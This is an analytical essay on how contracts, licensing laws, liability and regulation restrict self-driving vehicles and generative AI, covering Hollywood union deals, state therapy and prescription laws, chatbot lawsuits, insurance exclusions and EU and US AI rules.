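Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out in advance who is responsible for how a self-driving car drives. A company that wants the government to authorise a car as self-driving must become the car's "authorised self-driving entity" and take responsibility for its driving. The person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but must take over when the car signals them to. An authorised car must drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver.

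Under an earlier law, from 2018, the car's insurer compensates the victim, who does not have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the maker. The maker therefore faces claims from a few insurers, which it can foresee and negotiate, instead of many separate lawsuits. It also has to be more open with regulators, because the 2024 Act makes it a crime to withhold or falsify safety information, as Cruise did. The government planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

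### Bills to keep a person in the cab

American unions, led by the Teamsters, have campaigned for laws requiring a human operator in heavy trucks and robotaxis. Such manning rules would remove most of the saving from automation. If a truck covers 100,000 miles a year and its driver costs 80 cents a mile, doing without the driver saves $80,000 a year, worth about $537,000 over ten years at 8% interest. An operator on board would also be subject to the federal limit of 11 hours' driving a day, unless regulators changed it, so the truck could not run through the night.

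In 2023 and again in 2024, California's legislature passed a bill requiring a human operator in heavy driverless trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both, arguing that the DMV already had the power to regulate the trucks. Heavy driverless trucks still stayed off the state's roads, as the unions that backed the bills had wanted, because the DMV's own rules barred driverless vehicles of more than about 10,000 pounds.

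That protection is weakening. In April 2025 the California DMV proposed issuing permits for testing and then deploying heavy driverless vehicles, and FreightWaves' *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end* described the change as a possible end to the de facto ban. The DMV revised its proposals twice. The last round of comments closed in February 2026, and the new rules followed in April. Truck makers would still have to earn permits in stages, so drivers face a gradual change. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor could sign a bill like those he vetoed.

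New York law requires drivers to keep a hand on the wheel, and Waymo has tested in New York City with a specialist in the driver's seat. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in January 2026 to allow commercial robotaxis outside New York City, but withdrew the plan the next month because the legislature did not support it. Boston city councillors, with the Teamsters' support, proposed in 2025 requiring a human safety operator in every driverless car. Taxi drivers cannot close a port as dockworkers can, but they and the Teamsters can lobby the officials who have to change the law before a robotaxi company can start.

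### How much of the delay was technical

The engineering took years even in places with few restrictions. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and it opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to IIHS. Arizona had welcomed such companies, so regulation can explain little of those 11 years. Texas passed a law allowing driverless vehicles in 2017, but Aurora, the first company to haul freight there regularly in heavy trucks with nobody at the wheel, did not start until spring 2025. Within weeks Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat. The request came from the truck's manufacturer, Paccar, rather than a union or regulator, and Aurora said its system did not need an observer.

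The number of companies has also fallen, though no one banned them. The California State Assembly counted 36 companies with permits to test with a driver, down from 58 at the peak, and only six that had received permits to test without one. Some probably merged or moved to other states, but many found the work too hard or too expensive.

Regulation had more effect once the vehicles worked. California's weight limit kept driverless trucks off its roads for at least a year after Texas had them, and Europe's approval system kept Tesla's city driving out for more than three years. The California DMV's suspension of Cruise removed one company but may have helped public acceptance of the others by showing that the DMV would act. The suspension did not stop robotaxis in general, since Waymo grew while it was in force.

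It is still unclear whether robotaxis make money. Alphabet does not publish Waymo's profits separately, and the group of ventures that includes Waymo loses billions of dollars a year. The cars need expensive sensors and depots, and they still need staff to help them remotely when they get stuck. New York's law may be keeping out a profitable service in one of the country's largest taxi markets, but until Waymo shows a profit in San Francisco or Phoenix, nobody can say how much the law costs the company.

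## Limits placed on generative AI by contracts, licensing laws and liability

In California, a robotaxi company needs a state permit to carry passengers, but a company can put a general-purpose chatbot online without one. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, speech or video on request, using patterns learned from very large collections of examples. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the best-known example, in November 2022. Unions, legislatures, courts and insurers began to restrict this software after people had started using it, and most of their rules are less than four years old.

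### What Hollywood's writers won

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) went on strike against the film and television studios on 2 May 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared. According to Fortune (2023), the studios thought it too early to negotiate over AI and wanted to wait until 2026. The strike lasted 148 days, and the contract that ended it included detailed rules on AI.

*Artificial Intelligence*, from the guild's eastern branch (WGAE), lists those rules. The central one is that AI is not a writer. If a studio hands a writer an unpublished script that AI produced, the script does not count as earlier work, so the studio must treat the writer as the screenplay's first author. If an original screenplay costs $100,000 and a rewrite costs $40,000, a studio without the rule could generate a draft, hire a writer to fix it and save $60,000. With the rule, the studio owes the full $100,000,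 so the saving S in the adoption test is zero for that use of AI, however cheap the software becomes.

Studios must also tell writers when material they hand over came from AI, and cannot make writers use AI. Writers may choose to use it if the studio agrees. These rules apply when a studio hires a writer. Copyright law gives studios a separate reason to hire one, because American courts have refused copyright to works with no human author.

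The contract did not stop studios from training AI on scripts they owned, and the guild only reserved the right to argue that such training was illegal. It also did not stop studios from hiring fewer writers because each one worked faster with AI. The best protection against that may be a staffing rule that does not mention AI. It requires some series to employ two writers during production in addition to the showrunner, the writer in charge.

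Members ratified the next contract in April 2026 with 90% in favour, according to WGA (2026). It runs to May 2030. According to the guild's summary, it keeps all the AI rules of 2023 and extends the manning rule to more pay-television and streaming series. Its one new AI term requires a company that licenses writers' work for training a commercial AI system to notify the guild in writing. The guild can ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but the company does not have to pay them.

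The writers' guild had other priorities in 2026 and used much of its limited bargaining power on health cover. Its health fund was running short, partly because there were fewer jobs, and the deal is expected to bring the fund at least $321 million more over four years.

### Replicas and synthetic performers

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also struck in 2023. Its rules distinguish digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a real actor's voice or likeness, from synthetics, which are AI-generated characters that viewers would take for human actors but not for any particular actor. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes how the 2023 rules changed.

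| Subject | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Replica made from existing footage without a scan | Not covered explicitly | Same protection as a scanned replica |
| Replica that the studio did not make | Consent needed, pay open to negotiation | At least the daily minimum, plus payments for reuse |
| Replica used to dub a performance into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that start filming from July 2027 |
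| Replica used during a strike | No specific rule | Banned where the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |
| Synthetic in a human role | Studio must notify the union and bargain | Studio must also show "significant additional value" |
| Performances licensed to train another company's public AI system | No specific rule | Notice to the union and a meeting on request |

The strike clause protects the union's main source of bargaining power. The dockworkers' strikes worked because ships could not unload without dockworkers. If a studio could finish a film with replicas of the actors on the picket line, a strike would cost it much less.

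The union had wanted studios to pay whatever they saved by using a synthetic performer into a fund, an idea nicknamed the "Tilly Tax" after the AI character Tilly Norwood. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* cites studio sources as saying that the studios refused because they were not yet using synthetics. They agreed instead that a synthetic must add significant value compared with both a human actor and a digital replica of one. If the two sides disagree, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages larger than an actor's fee.

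The contract does not define "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argues that this uncertainty is a deterrent, and expects each dispute to take about a month. A month's delay costs a production roughly the same whether the part is large or small. A $200,000 delay, for example, would outweigh the saving on a minor role that pays $10,000 but not on a lead that pays $5 million. The process is therefore likely to protect ordinary actors better than stars, unless a studio settles many small roles in one negotiation.

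Under SAG-AFTRA's 2025 commercials contract, an advertiser that uses a replica to generate a performance must pay one and a half times the normal session fee, and other terms remove the cost advantage of synthetic performers, according to the union. The directors' guild's 2026 contract reinforces directors' authority over AI-generated footage and makes employers pay for a training programme, according to Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*.

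Actors ratified their contract in June with 91% in favour. It runs for four years instead of the usual three, an extension the studios proposed for stability, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). Union members ratified separate four-year contracts for television animation in October (Ray, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*, 2026). The main contract fixes actors' AI terms until mid-2030, although the technology has changed a great deal since 2023.

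### Compliance, and work outside the contracts

There is little public evidence on whether studios follow the rules. The best-documented dispute concerns a video game, which a separate contract covers. In May 2025 Fortnite introduced a Darth Vader character that talked to players in an AI version of James Earl Jones's voice. Jones had agreed to such uses before he died. SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, alleging that the game's production company had not notified or bargained with the union before replacing the actors who used to imitate the voice.

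The gaming site Gaming Amigos reports that SAG-AFTRA's unfair labor practice charge over the AI Darth Vader in Fortnite was dropped around the time a new games contract took effect in July. In April 2026 Fortnite's owner, Epic Games, released a feature that lets users add their own AI characters, according to Carcasole, in *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite*. The charge may have helped the union get a contract, but it did not keep AI voices out of the game.

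Studios are also hiring people to work with AI, which the contracts allow. At the end of June 2026, nearly 30 of 250 vacancies at the main studios involved AI, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation described in *La inteligencia artificial irrumpe en Hollywood* (Bahamonde, 2026).

The clearest movement of work outside union contracts is into micro-dramas, series of very short episodes that people watch on their phones. The Ankler describes the American ones as largely non-union and expects AI to change writers' terms there first. If a studio that belongs to the employers' group starts making more than a few micro-dramas, the actors' union may ask to negotiate terms. If the talks fail, the union can only publish advice to its members.

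China had no such contract for micro-dramas, and its producers released about 128,000 of them in the first quarter of 2026, more than 95% made with AI, according to The Ankler. One actor who had appeared in about 200 over two years had one booking this year and was selling chillies. Caixin Global's *How AI Took Over China's Micro Drama Industry in 90 Days* (2026) dates the collapse in work to February, when ByteDance released Seedance 2.0, a video model that could generate scenes that had needed a crew and days of filming.

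The 95% figure probably overstates the change in what people watch, because producers can release huge numbers of AI series cheaply. Gizmodo's *As That Whole Tilly Norwood Thing Peters Out* cites a ranking in which AI made 89 of the 100 most popular titles in May, but only in the animation category. ByteDance supplied the AI model and distributed the series, and its distribution platform had also cut subsidies for live-action series. Nobody has separated the effects of these actions.

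Hollywood's contracts have not protected the total number of jobs. Their AI clauses can protect a role only in a film made under the contract. From October 2022 to February 2026, production jobs in Los Angeles County fell by more than 35%, according to Duke University. AI cannot explain most of that, because much of the fall came before AI video was good enough to use. The media scholars Miranda Banks and Kate Fortmueller argue in UCI School of Social Ecology's *Rewriting Hollywood's digital script* that streaming had already undermined writers' and actors' pay.

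### Two states and the licence to practise

In August 2025, Illinois used its licensing requirement for therapists to stop AI from replacing them. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional provides it. A therapist may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but needs the client's written consent before using it on recorded sessions. AI may not converse with clients as a therapist or make treatment decisions, and a therapist must approve any treatment plan it drafts. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 for each violation.

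The law had some immediate effect. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that Ash, a therapy app, had blocked users in Illinois, while other developers had changed nothing and were waiting for the law to become clearer. Illinois has about 4% of the American population, so a national app can leave the state without losing many users and has little reason to redesign its product. People in Illinois can still discuss their problems with general chatbots such as ChatGPT, whose makers do not sell them as therapy. The law therefore does more to protect therapists' work than to control where distressed people seek advice.

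Utah used its power over licences to let AI do work normally reserved for doctors. A 2024 law allows the state's AI office to temporarily suspend rules for a company while the state monitors the results. In January 2026 the state announced that Doctronic, a health technology company, would let AI renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The trial covered about 190 common drugs that a doctor had already prescribed to the patient, and excluded painkillers that are prone to abuse and drugs for attention deficit disorder. Each renewal cost $4.

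Under Utah's plan, doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI acted alone. By the calculation used earlier for aircraft accidents, 250 renewals without a mistake would show with 95% confidence only that mistakes occur less than about once in 83 renewals. These checks might catch a badly designed system but not a rare and dangerous error. Still, the plan produces a kind of evidence the California tractor trial did not, because the AI handles real patients while a doctor can correct it.

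The two states differ partly because the work differs. Renewing a familiar drug is a narrow decision that a doctor can check quickly, while a therapist's mistakes may not show for months. But Illinois also wanted to protect therapists' role, and its law does not provide for a trial that might prove an AI therapist safe.

### Lawsuits and insurers

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following months of conversations with one. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let the case proceed on the basis that the app could be a defective product. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others. In August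 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI over his death.

Both companies changed their chatbots but did not withdraw them. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, and OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued. Legislators and regulators were pressing both companies at the same time, so the lawsuits probably explain only part of these changes.

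Courts can also hold a business responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars because the chatbot on its website had misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Businesses normally pass such risks to insurers, but insurers have started to refuse them. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover, available for use from January 2026. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions.

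An insurance exclusion matters most to small firms. Suppose a chatbot saves a clinic $50,000 a year but has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of leading to a $5 million judgment. The average loss is $5,000 a year, so a hospital group that could absorb the judgment would go ahead. A clinic with $1 million in assets would risk bankruptcy, and its owner might reasonably refuse to use the chatbot without insurance.

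Some insurers sell cover for AI errors. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from faulty chatbots through a start-up called Armilla, and Doctronic bought malpractice insurance for its AI before the Utah trial. An insurer that sells such cover has a reason to test the system first and to charge more if it performs badly. The effect of the exclusions depends on how many insurers adopt them and how much the specialist policies cost.

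### Europe's new liability rules

The European Union has made it easier to sue software makers. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

That would still be hard to prove about an AI system whose workings are secret, so the directive shifts some of the burden of proof. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is probably right. This would give Tesla or OpenAI a reason to disclose the kind of information that the aircraft manufacturers withheld from Europe's study of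 lone pilots. The maker also remains liable for defects introduced by later updates under its control.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so someone injured by a medical chatbot could sue under it but someone who lost savings on a chatbot's investment advice could not. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Since the new rules apply only to products sold from now on, it will be years before anyone can tell from court judgments how much they cost developers.

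### Permission from governments

The EU's AI Act instead imposes duties before harm occurs. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, deciding who gets credit or marking examinations. Developers of systems for these uses must manage risks, document how the systems work and let people oversee them. In July 2026 an amendment postponed most of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review. For AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, the amendment moved the start from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

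The delay came partly because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready. But a regulator has little leverage if it cannot say what compliance requires. Companies gained 12 to 16 months to install such systems and make them harder to remove, much as pilots and owners came to rely on the Citation exemptions.

In the United States, the dispute is over whether federal law should pre-empt, or override, state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considers too burdensome.

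Supporters of federal pre-emption of state AI laws argue that 50 sets of rules would burden small companies most and help China. Opponents answer that Congress has not passed a national standard, so overriding the states would leave many uses of AI unregulated. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, and states have continued to regulate AI. New York's law requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers.

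In November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed national rules for leading AI developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices, and the government could block dangerous training. A company that built a much stronger model would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

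The wait would recur with each generation of models, so it is more like losing time every year than losing it once. If a developer produced a much stronger model every nine months and could do nothing else useful while it waited, the cycle would lengthen to 11 or 12 months. In practice, the developer could do other research while waiting, so the delay would be shorter.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that an industry was shaping rules to its own advantage. The objection fits the risk assessments and resident evaluators, which favour large companies because they cost a small company about as much as a large one. Anthropic could easily afford them. The objection fits the mandatory wait less well, because the wait would fall hardest on the company with the strongest model and give its rivals time to catch up. Whether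 the plan amounts to capture therefore depends on details such as how large a company must be before the rules apply.

### How AI differs from a crane or an aircraft

Workers can picket a crane on a dock, but strikes and manning rules tied to a workplace have little effect on a chatbot, which may run in a data centre in another country and is open to anyone with an internet connection. A single state also finds it hard to keep a foreign service out. However, delivery over a network makes pressure on the provider more effective, because the provider can change the product for all users at once. Character.AI barred minors from its open-ended chats within a month of announcing the change, whereas a tractor maker would have had to find and modify every tractor.

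The adoption test assumes that a firm decides whether to use a machine. But an employee can use a chatbot free or for a small monthly fee without telling anyone, so a contract with the employer may not affect whether the employee uses it. The rule in the writers' contract that a studio must consent to AI use is hard to enforce against a writer working alone at home. An insurer's AI exclusion may leave a firm uninsured for a risk it does not know it has. Professional licences matter more in these conditions because they bind the individual. An Illinois therapist who lets AI treat a client can be fined even if no employer approved the software.

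Some developers publish the weights of their models, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then run these open-weight models privately and alter them. The developer cannot recall a published model the way Waymo recalled its faulty software, or block users in Illinois. This weakens government permission requirements and any control that relies on the provider. The EU's directive also exempts free software that developers supply outside a commercial activity.

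Contracts and liability rules still bind businesses that use freely available models. A company that builds a free model into a commercial product is liable under the directive for the defects it causes, and a studio that generates a synthetic actor with an open-weight model owes the union the same notice as one that pays for a commercial service. These rules do little to restrict a private person who runs a model at home.

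One AI model can draft scripts, answer patients' questions and write software, whereas a tomato harvester picks only tomatoes. A union in a single trade has little influence over how developers design such a model, because the developers have many other customers. The Atlantic dock contract can reserve some computer work for union members, but it cannot affect the model that other industries use.

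Rules for the developer of a generative model gain strength because one safety requirement affects every trade that uses the model. The threat of liability also grows, because a single defect can bring claims from many kinds of customer. Insurers can cover one crane that fails, but a faulty update could produce thousands of claims in the same week, which gives them good reason to exclude AI or charge heavily for it.

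### Organisational change and competition

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who study AI and policy, argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results can be checked and on open-ended ones. On this view, a hospital gains little from a better model until it has changed its procedures, trained its staff and settled who is responsible for mistakes. Unions, regulators and insurers can influence all of those steps.

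In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) reviewed about 160 sources on why organisations drop AI systems or never build them, then compared the results with recorded incidents and a survey of practitioners. They sorted the reasons into six groups, which include legal concerns, cost, poor data, weak management support and low customer demand. Many of the reasons had nothing to do with ethics, and some had little to do with the model. A system could fail because it did not fit existing work or because staff in a pilot did not use it. As with radiology software, good test results did not guarantee much use.

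A determinist would reply that competition overrides such obstacles, and that the Mechanize founders' warning about countries falling behind applies to firms too. A new company built around AI has nothing to reorganise, so it can undercut a studio or hospital that is slow to change. The Chinese micro-dramas are good evidence for this, since producers switched to AI within months and companies that could not adapt closed.

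Competition works that fast only where a newcomer can reach the customers. Micro-drama producers needed a video model and a place on a phone app, and ByteDance supplied both. A new AI therapy clinic in Illinois still needs a licensed therapist, and one elsewhere may need an insurer that will cover it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are therefore more likely to be right about medicine than about cheap entertainment. The studios fall between the two. A producer outside the union contracts can already make a film with a synthetic lead, and The New York Sun's *AI 'Actor' Tilly Norwood to Lead First Feature Film* reported in July 2026 that Tilly Norwood would star in one. The union says audiences are not interested in such films, and ticket sales will provide the first real evidence.
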